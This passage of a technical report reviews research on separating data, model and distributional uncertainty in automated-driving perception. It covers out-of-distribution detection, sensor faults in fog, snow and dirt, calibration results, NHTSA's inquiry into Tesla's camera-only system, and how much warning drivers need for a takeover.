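### Testing against a known answer

All these tests judge an uncertainty estimate indirectly, because nobody knows how uncertain a network should be about a photograph. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a known process to generate artificial outcomes for thirteen tables of real measurements. They calculated which underlying relationships remained plausible given the training sample, and could then compare the estimates of seventeen methods with the correct values.

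For a prediction with a squared-error penalty, their definition of total uncertainty has three parts:

expected error = noise + spread of plausible answers + (prediction − average plausible answer)²

The first part is data uncertainty, and the other two are epistemic. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a parked van. The noise has a variance of 1 m², and the training data support answers averaging 40 m with a variance of 4 m². If the network predicts 46 m, the last part is (46 − 40)² = 36 m² and the total is 41 m² (author's arithmetic). An ensemble whose members all predict about 46 m would show almost no epistemic uncertainty, although the correct value is 4 + 36 = 40 m².

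Most of the methods followed the spread of plausible answers more closely than the full epistemic value, so they missed the network's own bias. Wizgall and colleagues therefore come closer than the other researchers to testing for a model flaw. Their definition would capture a network that is too simple for its task, but not necessarily a batch of mislabelled signs, because they assume the process behind the recorded outcomes is known when they calculate the plausible answers.

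Two methods based on Gaussian processes, which evaluate a new input by its similarity to the training examples, came closest to the correct values. One of them, SNGP, was also among the twelve methods whose estimates were highly correlated in the ImageNet comparison. The two comparisons used different data and definitions of success, so neither result refutes the other. The spread of plausible answers grows both when examples are scarce and when whole regions of the data are missing, so even a perfect estimate of this single quantity would not separate model from distributional uncertainty.

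### What a classifier can reveal about unfamiliar inputs

Measuring distributional uncertainty separately from model uncertainty requires a score for how unfamiliar an input is. Many detectors take this score from a network built to classify familiar objects. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment can make such detectors reliable, because classifying familiar objects does not require the network to learn what a detector needs to recognise unfamiliar ones.

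Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem for feature-distance methods by training a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then testing it on images of dogs. The network had not been trained to distinguish dogs from cats, so it produced similar features for both, and the Mahalanobis distance separated the unfamiliar dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of just 0.537.

Even when the network has learned a useful feature, the detector has to find it among many irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average by choosing the best features in hindsight. But the best features for one set of unfamiliar images made the detector worse on others, and a developer cannot know in advance which set a car will encounter.

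Confidence-based detectors measure whether the network is unsure which of its known classes to choose, not whether the image is familiar. ImageNet includes photographs that show several objects and so have more than one correct label. The networks were unsure about these familiar photographs, and confidence scores separated them from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The detectors also often mistook unfamiliar images for familiar ones. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, fourteen networks accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

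Using only the epistemic part does not solve the problem, because a measure of model uncertainty can miss unfamiliar objects. As a training set grows, fewer parameter settings remain plausible. With unlimited data from the same distribution, model uncertainty would disappear, but unfamiliar objects would still exist. Li and colleagues tested this by adding a Bayesian final layer to a pretrained network and training the layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. It became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as it received more training images, until it performed much like a network with no measure of model uncertainty.

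This is the strongest evidence in these studies that model and distributional uncertainty are different quantities, and it weakens the case for using ensemble disagreement to measure both. If a manufacturer trains an ensemble on a very large set of motorway images, the ensemble's members may agree about nearly everything, including objects absent from those images.

Measuring how common an input is under the training distribution can still fail, though it seems more direct, and Li and colleagues explain why with a simple example. The familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs flags values far from 0 in either direction, for an AUROC of 0.855. A rule that flags only high values reaches 0.921 (author's arithmetic), but there would be no reason to choose it without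 knowing where the unfamiliar inputs lie.

Training a network on examples of unfamiliar inputs helps only if the examples resemble the inputs that appear later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then assigned bottles and cans to "anything else", but was less reliable with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. Li and colleagues mention automated driving as a case in which each unfamiliar input may differ from the last.

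A rare input and a truly new one can also look the same. Li and colleagues distinguish outliers, which may come from a thinly covered part of the training distribution, from inputs that belong to a different distribution. One picture of a strange sign does not show whether the sign is a rare type from the roads where the developers collected data or part of a new system of signs. Cutting the training examples of a sign from 1,000 to ten increases model uncertainty, and cutting them to zero makes the sign unfamiliar, but there may be little difference between one example and none.

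Unfamiliarity detectors can still be useful despite these arguments. Li and colleagues found that larger networks with more varied training do better, although on a difficult test even the largest had an error of more than 5% that no feature-based detector could have removed. A car can also use signals from outside the classifier, such as a second sensor or a map. Keeping a network's own features out of the OOD monitor, a rule from Dario and colleagues' work on aircraft landing, avoids some of the same problems.

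### Two words for many quantities

Perhaps researchers struggle to separate the two kinds of uncertainty because they have not defined them clearly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each refer to several quantities that can have different values. For example, "aleatoric" may refer to randomness in the training data, randomness in the test data, the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training, or the average entropy across the current parameter settings.

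Only the average entropy is easy to calculate, so researchers often use it in place of the others, though it can be a poor substitute. For the flat Dirichlet over three signs described earlier, the formula gave 0.833 of the 1.099 nats as data uncertainty and only 0.265 as reducible. If an unfamiliar sign in fact always means 60, enough training would eliminate all 1.099 nats, about four times the 0.265 given by the formula (author's arithmetic). Bickford Smith and colleagues attribute the correlated estimates in Mucsányi and colleagues' results to this kind of inaccuracy, which arises when data are limited.

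Their alternative starts with a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. It defines uncertainty as the loss the decision-maker expects from the best available action. The reducible part is the expected fall in that loss after receiving new data, and its size depends on which data are received.

For a car, new data might be the next camera image, a map entry or another year of training examples, and each could reduce the uncertainty by a different amount. The planner could then choose a response based on what that response is likely to reveal, without classifying the uncertainty as model or distributional.

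The car would have to predict what it would learn from each option. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that such predictions are less accurate when the model simulates new data badly, which is likely in an unfamiliar scene. They also conclude that a model's uncertainty is not a reliable sign of whether to trust the model, and that tests against outside evidence are essential.

### Do evidential networks solve the problem?

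Malinin and Gales designed their evidential network to separate data, model and distributional uncertainty. Critics doubt that the added Dirichlet distribution measures distributional uncertainty, partly because developers choose its target precision. The resulting number therefore partly reflects that choice.

Ranking inputs correctly may be enough for a single alarm, since engineers can set its threshold from data. It seems less adequate when a planner has to decide whether distributional or model uncertainty is larger, because a different target would change the comparison.

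Another criticism is that most evidential networks, like the original Prior Network, leave out the model term. Ulmer and colleagues point out that some later methods restore it, but this may bring back the extra computation that evidential networks were meant to avoid.

The survey nevertheless concludes that evidential learning lets users distinguish a lack of data from an input outside the training distribution, but its evidence is thin. Its picture of a separate Dirichlet shape for each source of uncertainty only shows the behaviour designers want, and its demonstration is the small iris example, where nobody knows exactly how uncertain the network should be.

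Toure and Stephens object that the Dirichlet is itself a strong assumption. Suppose half of the plausible parameter settings give a sign a 70% chance of reading 60, and the other half give it a 70% chance of reading 80. A single Dirichlet cannot peak at both predictions. An ensemble can represent the split directly, and so can an ensemble of Prior Networks.

In Mucsányi and colleagues' comparison, the two evidential methods were considerably better than the others at predicting their own mistakes on ImageNet, but they also classified fewer images correctly. When the researchers required similar accuracy from every method, the advantage disappeared. In a car, better error prediction is of limited value if the network also makes more errors.

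Training on out-of-distribution (OOD) images, as the original Prior Network does, can cause a similar problem. Li and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to be uncertain about a set of OOD images. It became better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%. A car with this problem might become less certain when classifying ordinary vehicles in unusual light. This objection does not apply to evidential methods that train without OOD images, though researchers still have to show that their networks give high uncertainty for the right inputs.

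### Evidence from driving data

Results from single photographs may not carry over to driving, where a network has to label thousands of points in each scene. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner, 2025) studies this task with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The network assigns each point to one of nineteen classes, such as road, car or building.

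The method fits bell curves to the network's internal features for each class. It treats the centres and widths of the curves as uncertain and draws twenty plausible versions, each of which classifies the point. Disagreement among the versions means high epistemic uncertainty. The method was tested on SemanticKITTI, a set of labelled driving scans, using objects excluded from training, including bins, placards and animals. The table compares it with an ensemble and with the same kind of bell-curve model without the twenty versions. All figures are percentages.

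| Method | AUROC | Average precision | False positives at 95% recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ensemble, total entropy | 73.03 | 16.14 | 76.48 |
| Bell curves, one version | 87.62 | 26.14 | 48.84 |
| Bell curves, twenty versions | 91.06 | 37.67 | 40.14 |

The best method can have a much higher AUROC than average precision because only average precision depends on how rare unfamiliar points are. Its AUROC of 91.06% means that it ranks an unfamiliar point above a familiar one about nine times in ten. Average precision is the share of flagged points that are really unfamiliar, averaged over all levels of recall. If 1% of points are unfamiliar, random guessing has an average precision of about 1%, so the method's 37.67% could be a large improvement even with many false alarms.

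The last column gives results at one demanding threshold, where the method detects 95% of unfamiliar points. Suppose a scan contains 10,000 points, of which 100 are unfamiliar. The method detects 95 of these but also flags 3,974 familiar ones, so only 2.3% of its alarms are correct (author's arithmetic). A car could not request a takeover for every flagged point. It would have to group the points into objects and check them across several scans, or accept a lower recall.

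Separating epistemic uncertainty from data uncertainty seems to explain only part of the improvement that Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner attribute to it. The model in the middle row, which has one version of the bell curves and does not estimate uncertainty about its parameters, already achieved 14.6 of the 18 percentage points gained in AUROC over the ensemble. Modelling each class's features therefore made the larger difference. The comparison also uses the ensemble's total entropy, so it does not show how well the ensemble's epistemic part alone would have done.

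The false alarms matter more than the averages for the proposal to match each response to a source of uncertainty. Some familiar objects that the network had misclassified, such as fences, poles and cyclists, also received high scores. The score therefore rises both for objects missing from the training data and for objects the network has learned badly, which are the two cases it would need to distinguish. Many of these alarms would count as successes if the aim were only to predict errors. The test also did not cover new countries or sensors, because the unfamiliar objects came from the same dataset as the familiar ones.

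Itkina and Kochenderfer (2022) divide a trajectory predictor's uncertainty another way, according to whether it comes from a road user's past behaviour, the structure of the road, or the social context, meaning the other road users nearby. If a cyclist's future path is uncertain, for example, an engineer can see whether the uncertainty comes from the cyclist's earlier movement or the layout of the junction.

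This division could help a planner leave more room around an erratic cyclist and slow down before a confusing junction. But it identifies only where the uncertainty lies, not its cause. High uncertainty about the road could mean that the junction is of a new type or that the training data included too few junctions like it.

Toure and Stephens instead split epistemic uncertainty into a score for each class. The score is the variance of the class's probability across the plausible parameter settings, divided by twice its average probability. Without this division, rare classes would contribute almost nothing to the result. Using the scores to decide which photographs of eyes to refer to a doctor reduced a measure of the risk from missed disease by 34.7% compared with using mutual information. A car could similarly give more weight to confusion between a shadow and a person than to confusion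 between a van and a lorry, whatever the source of the confusion.

### Which separations the evidence supports

The table shows what each group separated and how far it succeeded.

| Study | Data | Separation tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mucsányi and colleagues | Photographs | Data from epistemic, using corrupted images | Formulas failed; two specialised scores had a correlation of 0.15 |
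| De Jong and colleagues | Photographs, wine measurements, brain recordings | Data from model, using smaller training sets | Ensemble's epistemic estimate passed on ImageNet; data estimate failed |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Text | Data from epistemic | Data estimate followed annotators' uncertainty on reviews |
| Wizgall and colleagues | Tables with artificial outcomes | Data from epistemic, including the model's bias | Most methods missed the bias |
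| Li and colleagues | Mainly photographs | Unfamiliar from familiar inputs | Model uncertainty became a worse detector as training data grew |
| Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner | LiDAR scans | Unfamiliar from familiar objects | AUROC of 91.06%, with high scores for some misclassified familiar objects |

In Malinin and Gales's experiment with noisy digits, one measure separated distributional from data uncertainty but another did not. The experiment did not estimate model uncertainty. Neither it nor the studies above varied all three sources of uncertainty and checked a separate estimate of each.

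De Jong and colleagues' two properties suggest how to design such a test. Engineers could take a set of traffic signs and independently vary how many training examples each type has, how legible the pictures are, and whether a type appears in training at all. Each of the three estimates should rise with its own source of uncertainty and stay the same when the other two change, which makes nine checks. The hardest check would compare a sign that has a handful of training examples with one that has none, because the images may look similar even though the proposed responses differ.

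## Where sensor faults and bad weather fall in the division

Engineers can vary a traffic sign's legibility and familiarity independently in a laboratory, but on the road, dirt on a camera lens changes both at once. It removes detail from the image and produces a type of image that the training data may lack.

Researchers classify sensor faults and bad weather differently. Patel and Jung (2025), in *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory*, label rain and fog noise in LiDAR data as aleatoric, and the performance of the LiDAR sensor as both aleatoric and epistemic. Hodge and colleagues list blurred camera images, vibration from worn sensor mountings, and more rain or fog than the designers expected as causes of distribution shift. Gerber and colleagues count a dirty lens as an input-quality problem within the model's intended scope. All these labels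 can be correct, because the right one depends on how much of the scene is obscured and what data the model was trained on.

### One dirty lens and two models

Suppose grime builds up on the front camera of a car that passes the temporary 60 sign every day. One version of the car's sign-reading model was trained only on pictures taken through clean lenses, and a later version was also trained on pictures taken through dirty ones.

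At first the film is thin enough that a person could still read the sign in the picture, so the information is there. The first model is uncertain because it has never processed such soft, grey images. This uncertainty is distributional, and training on similar images would reduce it. The later model was trained on such images and may read the sign without difficulty.

After some weeks the film hides the digit, so both models have data uncertainty. The first model also has distributional uncertainty, because the picture is still unlike its training data.

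If both models were ideal Prior Networks, the first would output a flat Dirichlet for this picture and the second a sharp one, so only the first would show much distributional uncertainty. This difference would come only from their training sets.

Dirty-lens training images can also create a model flaw. Suppose the developers collected nearly all of them on a motorway with a limit of 80. The model may learn that a blurred, grey sign means 80, and then misread a dirty-lens image of a 60 sign with high confidence. The members of an ensemble trained on the same images would probably all make the same mistake.

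| Training images | Thin film, digit legible | Thick film, digit hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clean lenses only | Distributional uncertainty | Distributional and data uncertainty |
| A few dirty-lens images | Model uncertainty | Model and data uncertainty |
| Many varied dirty-lens images | Little uncertainty | Data uncertainty |
| Many dirty-lens images, nearly all of 80 signs | Confident error | Confident error |

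Hodge and colleagues classify camera faults as covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the relationship between inputs and labels, p(y | x), does not. Dirt on the lens can change p(y | x) too. If a smear fills the gap at the top of the 6 on a 60 speed-limit sign, the sign looks like an ordinary 80. In training, such pictures nearly always came from 80 signs, but with the dirty lens some come from 60 signs. The picture looks clear and familiar, so neither a data-uncertainty estimate nor a familiarity score is likely to reveal the problem.

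The slow build-up also makes detection harder, because each day's pictures look much like the previous day's. A monitor that compares new pictures with recent ones may never raise an alarm. Comparing new pictures with the original training set avoids this, but engineers still have to decide how much dirt is too much.

For every entry in the table, the most useful repair is to wash the lens. Engineers can identify that repair from the physical cause, but not from the type of uncertainty. NHTSA (2026) used a similar distinction in a July letter to Tesla about its driver assistance system. The agency defined reduced visibility as circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear", and noted that wipers may deal with general rain, headlights with darkness and exposure compensation with bright light.

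### What weather and misalignment do to each sensor

Cameras use visible light, LiDAR uses laser pulses and radar uses radio waves. Their different wavelengths explain most of the differences in how they perform in bad weather. Car radar at 77 GHz has a wavelength of about 4 mm, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so fog barely affects it.

| Condition | Camera | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
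| Fog | Scattered light washes out contrast, especially at a distance | Droplets weaken the pulses and can return false echoes | Little effect |
| Heavy rain | Drops on the lens blur the picture, and spray hides vehicles | Spray returns false echoes, and a wet road reflects pulses away from the sensor | Shorter range and more clutter |
| Low sun | Bright areas saturate and lose all detail | Sunlight adds background noise | Little effect |
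| Heavy snow | Flakes hide objects, and slush covers the lens | Flakes return false echoes, and slush covers the window | Wet snow or ice on the cover can block the signal |
| Misalignment | Objects appear in the wrong direction | Objects appear in the wrong place | Objects appear in the wrong direction |

A short calculation shows how quickly fog removes information. Visibility, V, is commonly defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its original value. In even fog, the share of contrast left at distance d is:

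0.05^(d/V)

A LiDAR pulse has to travel out and back, so if fog weakens the laser about as much as visible light, the share of the echo left is:

0.05^(2d/V)

In fog with a visibility of 60 m, a pedestrian 30 m away keeps 22% of their contrast in the camera image, but their LiDAR echo is only 5% as strong as in clear air. For a pedestrian 60 m away, the figures are 5% and 0.25% (author's arithmetic). Whether a network can still detect the pedestrian at 22% contrast depends on its training, so the same fog may cause data uncertainty in one car and distributional uncertainty in another.

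Misalignment is harder to classify. If a knock turns a camera by one degree, an object 100 m ahead appears 1.7 m to one side, about half the width of a motorway lane (author's arithmetic). The picture stays sharp and familiar, and the model may identify everything in it correctly. The error arises when the car converts positions in the picture into positions on the road, so the model's uncertainty about the picture need not change.

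### Objects that leave no trace

A sensor can also miss an object completely. If the worker at the roadworks steps behind the parked van, the camera captures the van clearly but not the worker. A detector that reports one van with high confidence is correct about the image. Its uncertainty estimate cannot reflect the hidden worker because the image contains no trace of them.

LiDAR has a similar problem with missing returns. A dark surface may absorb most of a pulse, and a smooth, angled one may reflect it away from the car. The sensor then records no echo, just as it would for open sky.

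Most detectors attach uncertainty to the objects they report, so an object that never makes the list has no uncertainty score. This also affects how researchers test the scores. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, measured whether a detector's confidence matched its precision, the share of reported boxes that corresponded to real objects. They sorted the boxes into 25 bands by confidence and calculated:

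calibration error = Σ (share of boxes in band) × |average confidence − precision|

If a detector reports ten boxes at 90% confidence and nine are real, its calibration error is zero, whether the street contains nine objects or ninety. Beemelmanns and colleagues also measured how well the detector estimated its uncertainty about position, but only for boxes that matched a real object. Missed objects do lower the accuracy scores, which the paper reports separately. An engineer who looks only at calibration could therefore approve a detector that misses most pedestrians in fog.

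One solution is to estimate uncertainty for places as well as objects. *OCCUQ* (Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues, 2025) divides the space around a car into half-metre cubes, predicts what occupies each cube, and attaches an uncertainty to every prediction, even "unoccupied". This gives the space behind the van an uncertainty score, but the network still has to learn to make that score high.

A more dependable method is to use geometry to trace the sensors' lines of sight, mark the space behind the van as unobserved, and plan as if somebody might step out of it. UN Regulation 157 takes the same approach to lane changes. But this works only if the car has detected the van and its own sensors are performing as expected. In fog, the car also needs to know how far away its sensors can currently detect objects.

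### Scores under graded corruption

Heidrich and colleagues tested whether uncertainty rises when cameras degrade. They used nuScenes, a set of city drives recorded with six cameras, and a version of it with simulated faults added. The tests covered five kinds of corruption, such as fog, snow and missing cameras, each at three severities. Their monitor uses a feature-distance method.

Average accuracy, measured as the overlap between the predicted and true occupied space on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.329 on clean images to 0.242 on corrupted ones. The table shows how well each score separated corrupted scenes from clean ones.

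| Uncertainty score | AUROC, whole scene corrupted | AUROC, front camera only | Time per scene |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Entropy of one network | 0.541 | 0.500 | 0.42 s |
| Dropout, 5 runs | 0.630 | 0.512 | 2.11 s |
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.696 | 0.553 | 2.11 s |
| Feature distance | 0.802 | 0.578 | 0.45 s |

The first row is worrying because the network's entropy hardly changed while its accuracy fell by about a quarter. Feature distance did much better, and at the highest snow severity it separated corrupted scenes from clean ones almost completely.

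But the front-camera column is closest to the dirty-lens case, and there every method was near chance. At 95% recall, even the best had a false-positive rate of 94%. Heidrich and colleagues compared average scores over large areas, so the parts of the scene that the other five cameras covered may have diluted the effect of the fault. Scoring each camera separately might help, although they did not test this.

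The feature-distance score was also high around a construction site with many traffic cones and rare signs. Heidrich and colleagues consider this correct, since such objects were uncommon in training. But because snow on the road and unfamiliar roadworks can both raise the score, a car could not use it to choose between two responses.

Beemelmanns and colleagues used the same source of simulated faults to test two detectors that draw boxes around objects, one using cameras and the other LiDAR. They compared the original confidence scores with scores corrected separately for each object class using clean data. Another version of the correction also used how familiar each detected object's features were. The table gives the calibration error in per cent, averaged over ten kinds of corruption at three severities.

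| Detector | Confidence score | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Camera | Original | 8.6 | 13.0 |
| Camera | Corrected | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Camera | Corrected, with familiarity | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| LiDAR | Original | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| LiDAR | Corrected | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| LiDAR | Corrected, with familiarity | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Corruption made all the scores less reliable. Familiarity helped by only about 0.2 percentage points, and the ordinary correction accounted for most of the improvement. Familiarity helped more when Beemelmanns and colleagues developed the camera system on drives in Boston and tested it in Singapore, reducing the error from 5.1% to 3.6%. That suggests it may be more useful for a new place than for a damaged image. The faults in both studies were simulated, so neither shows how real fog or slush would affect the scores.

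### When sensors disagree

A car with several kinds of sensor can compare their outputs. If the LiDAR and radar both detect a van 40 m ahead and the camera does not, the camera is the likely source of the problem. With only two sensors, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is wrong. Comparison is particularly useful for detecting misalignment, because a single van will appear in two places even though each sensor's data look normal.

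This reasoning fails when one cause affects several sensors. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss 1% of obstacles in ordinary weather and 50% in heavy snow, and that heavy snow makes up 1% of driving. Each sensor then misses 1.49% of obstacles overall. Multiplying those rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.022%, but the true rate is 0.26%, about twelve times as high, and 96% of the joint misses happen in snow (author's arithmetic, assuming independent errors within each kind of weather).

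In the snow, a majority vote can make matters worse, because the radar may be the only sensor that detects the van and the blinded camera and LiDAR would outvote it. A monitor that checks for conflict between sensors would also treat the agreement between the camera and LiDAR as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Many systems combine sensor data inside a neural network, which makes a fault harder to isolate. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) criticises earlier driving systems for using uncertainty only after the network has formed its prediction. By then, the network has already mixed features from the damaged sensor with good ones, so it needs an estimate of reliability that reflects the sensor itself before it combines them. *UECP* (2026), which concerns vehicles that share sensor data, warns that a model's confidence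 often doesn't show how reliable the shared evidence is.

The benefit of uncertainty in fusion appears modest so far. *CRUISE* (2026) reports a mean average precision of 65.9% across motion blur, overexposure, underexposure and LiDAR noise, compared with 62.0% to 64.0% for four other uncertainty methods. Its method took 0.70 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 10 m. In a second set of tests, the four other methods reached only 30% to 32% with underexposed camera images but 48% to 49% with LiDAR jitter, so a second sensor did not make up for the dark images. Each of these faults affects only one type of sensor, so the results do not show what would happen in heavy snow.

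### Checking the sensor directly

Engineers can also look for the fault itself. Dirt stays in the same place in the image while the road moves past, so a blockage detector can search for patches that stay blurred. A calibration check can test whether an object's edges in the LiDAR data line up with its edges in the camera image. The car can estimate visibility by measuring the contrast of objects at known distances.

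These checks give more specific information than a learned uncertainty score. "Left camera blocked" identifies the component and suggests a repair, while a high score might result from dirt, snow or an unfamiliar vehicle. But a direct check finds only the faults its designers anticipated. Heidrich and colleagues compared their score with ensembles and dropout but not with a blockage detector, so their experiment does not show whether the score or the detector would register a dirty lens first.

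Direct checks can also fail on real roads. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-only driver assistance system that a person must supervise. Tesla began removing radar from the system in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when the cameras' performance had degraded. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

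NHTSA identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. According to Tesla's analysis, a later software update might have affected three of them. NHTSA found further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These crashes are examples of the missing-object problem, since the cars had no second type of sensor to check the cameras against.

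These findings do not provide a detection rate, because investigators selected cases that had ended in a crash. NHTSA has not concluded that the system is defective, but in March it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it comes into view, and which conditions it cannot recognise. It also requested records about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras.

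Direct measurements can be combined with learned scores. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, designed a system for automated parking that measures light, rain, fog and snow and sorts each into bands. The densest fog band, for example, covers visibility below 60 m. A Bayesian network, which calculates how probabilities depend on one another, combines these conditions with uncertainty from the model and its data to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

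They also used simulated drives to refine the limits automatically. For one combination of light, speed and rain, the resulting rules allow the car to operate only when the fog value is below 2,615. Elsewhere in the paper this value is visibility in metres, so the rule would permit driving in thick fog and forbid it in clear air. An engineer can spot and correct this mistake in a written rule much more easily than inside a neural network.

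### When a safe stop needs the faulty sensor

A sensor fault, like a model flaw, can impair a safe stop. The car needs a view to the side and behind to reach the hard shoulder, so dirt on a side camera may barely affect ordinary motorway driving but rule out the car's safest way to stop.

The car must therefore determine which manoeuvres its remaining sensors can support. If the side camera is blocked but radar and LiDAR still cover that side, it may still be able to pull onto the shoulder. If snow has degraded all three, it may have to slow down and stop in its lane, where drivers behind will also have trouble seeing it. If it waits until the sensors fail completely, it may not be able to do even that, so it should act while it can still complete a stop.

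The location and physical cause of a problem are a better guide to which manoeuvres remain possible than a label such as "data uncertainty" or "distributional uncertainty". They also matter for a handover, because a dirty camera lens does not affect the driver's own view but fog does.

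## How much warning drivers need and how much monitors give

A driver who has been reading cannot take over at once, even with a clear view of the road. They have to put the book down, look up, work out what is happening and decide what to do. An uncertainty estimate can guide a handover only if it rises early enough for the driver to do all of this.

### From the alert to the first deliberate action

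Takeover time is the interval between the request and the start of manual driving, but researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some measure until the driver is physically ready, for example with hands back on the wheel. Others measure until the first deliberate input, which they usually detect when the steering wheel turns by more than 2° or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and chose the second definition. They argue that physical readiness is largely a reflex and that the time it takes varies little between scenarios.

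Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis of 129 studies, cited in the review, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The means it averaged ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers give a much lower average of 1.14 seconds. Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, explains that these records came from field tests of autonomous vehicles in California. Test drivers are presumably paid to watch the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a book would take over.

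Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, and an average doesn't show these slow drivers, who are the most likely to crash. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent.

How quickly drivers take over depends on both what they were doing and the traffic around them. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, a phone conversation changed the average takeover time by less than half a second, perhaps because it leaves the eyes free, while dense traffic added about a second. In a separate experiment by Li and colleagues, younger drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, and older drivers took 4.33. The scenario in that experiment was less urgent, which may explain part of the difference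 from the phone experiment.

The table shows what the spread in takeover times means for a warning of a given length. The means and standard deviations come from Liang and colleagues' summary of those two experiments. The last three columns are this report's own calculations, which assume that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for data with a long right tail.

| Driver and situation | Mean (standard deviation) | No deliberate action after 3 s | After 7 s | After 10 s |
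|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Younger, no other task, light traffic | 2.58 s (0.97) | 28% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Younger, on the phone, dense traffic | 3.66 s (1.24) | 67% | 2% | under 1% |
| Younger, reading, light traffic | 3.61 s (1.79) | 56% | 5% | 1% |
| Older, reading, light traffic | 4.33 s (1.84) | 76% | 8% | 1% |

The three-second column is probably too pessimistic, because drivers act faster when they have less time. In a study by Gold and colleagues, drivers acted after 2.10 seconds when given five seconds' warning and after 2.89 seconds when given seven. The ten-second column may be too optimistic, because a log-normal curve fitted to a mean and a standard deviation can miss the very slowest drivers.

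### From acting to driving well

A driver who has braked may still not know what is in the next lane. The time budget (the time from the takeover request until the system can no longer cope) therefore has to be longer than the takeover time. Researchers have most often used seven seconds, but Gold and colleagues found that drivers given that long still had low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was around them, what it meant and what would happen next.

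Liang and colleagues treat the budget as a sum:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

Across ten studies that each recommended a time budget, the average buffer was 6.00 seconds. Adding the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds gives a budget of 8.65 seconds. One study recommended 15 seconds, which raises the average, but without it the buffer would still be 5.3 seconds (author's arithmetic). In another experiment, which tested buffers of three to six seconds, four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the target rate. By any of these estimates, most of the budget covers the time after the driver's first deliberate action.

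According to Liang and colleagues, outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond the driver's takeover time, but get worse when the budget becomes unnecessarily long. They suggest that a car should predict each driver's takeover time and adapt the budget to it. To do this, the car would have to monitor the driver's state as well as its own.

The driver's state is hard to assess. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road is only weakly related to taking over safely. It models a driver who misjudges distances, reacts strongly to objects that approach fast, and acts after a delay. The model adjusts these traits to the individual based on how the driver uses the wheel and pedals. In a study with 41 participants, it predicted more of the hazardous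 takeovers, and predicted them earlier, than versions that did not adjust. A car could use such a model to correct a bad takeover, but not in the same way to decide whether to hand over, because the model needs the driver's first actions to adapt.

On real roads, a conflict can get worse after the handover. Wang and Zhou collected data on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before.

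The drivers may still have responded well, because brakes need time to reduce a closing speed. The estimated median time for the conflict to ease was 2.1 seconds, and about a quarter of conflicts had not eased after five seconds. These drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and in most takeovers of this kind the driver chooses when to take over, without any request. A Level 3 driver who is reading a book when a takeover request arrives is not watching the road and has not chosen the moment.

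### What a camera can see ten seconds ahead

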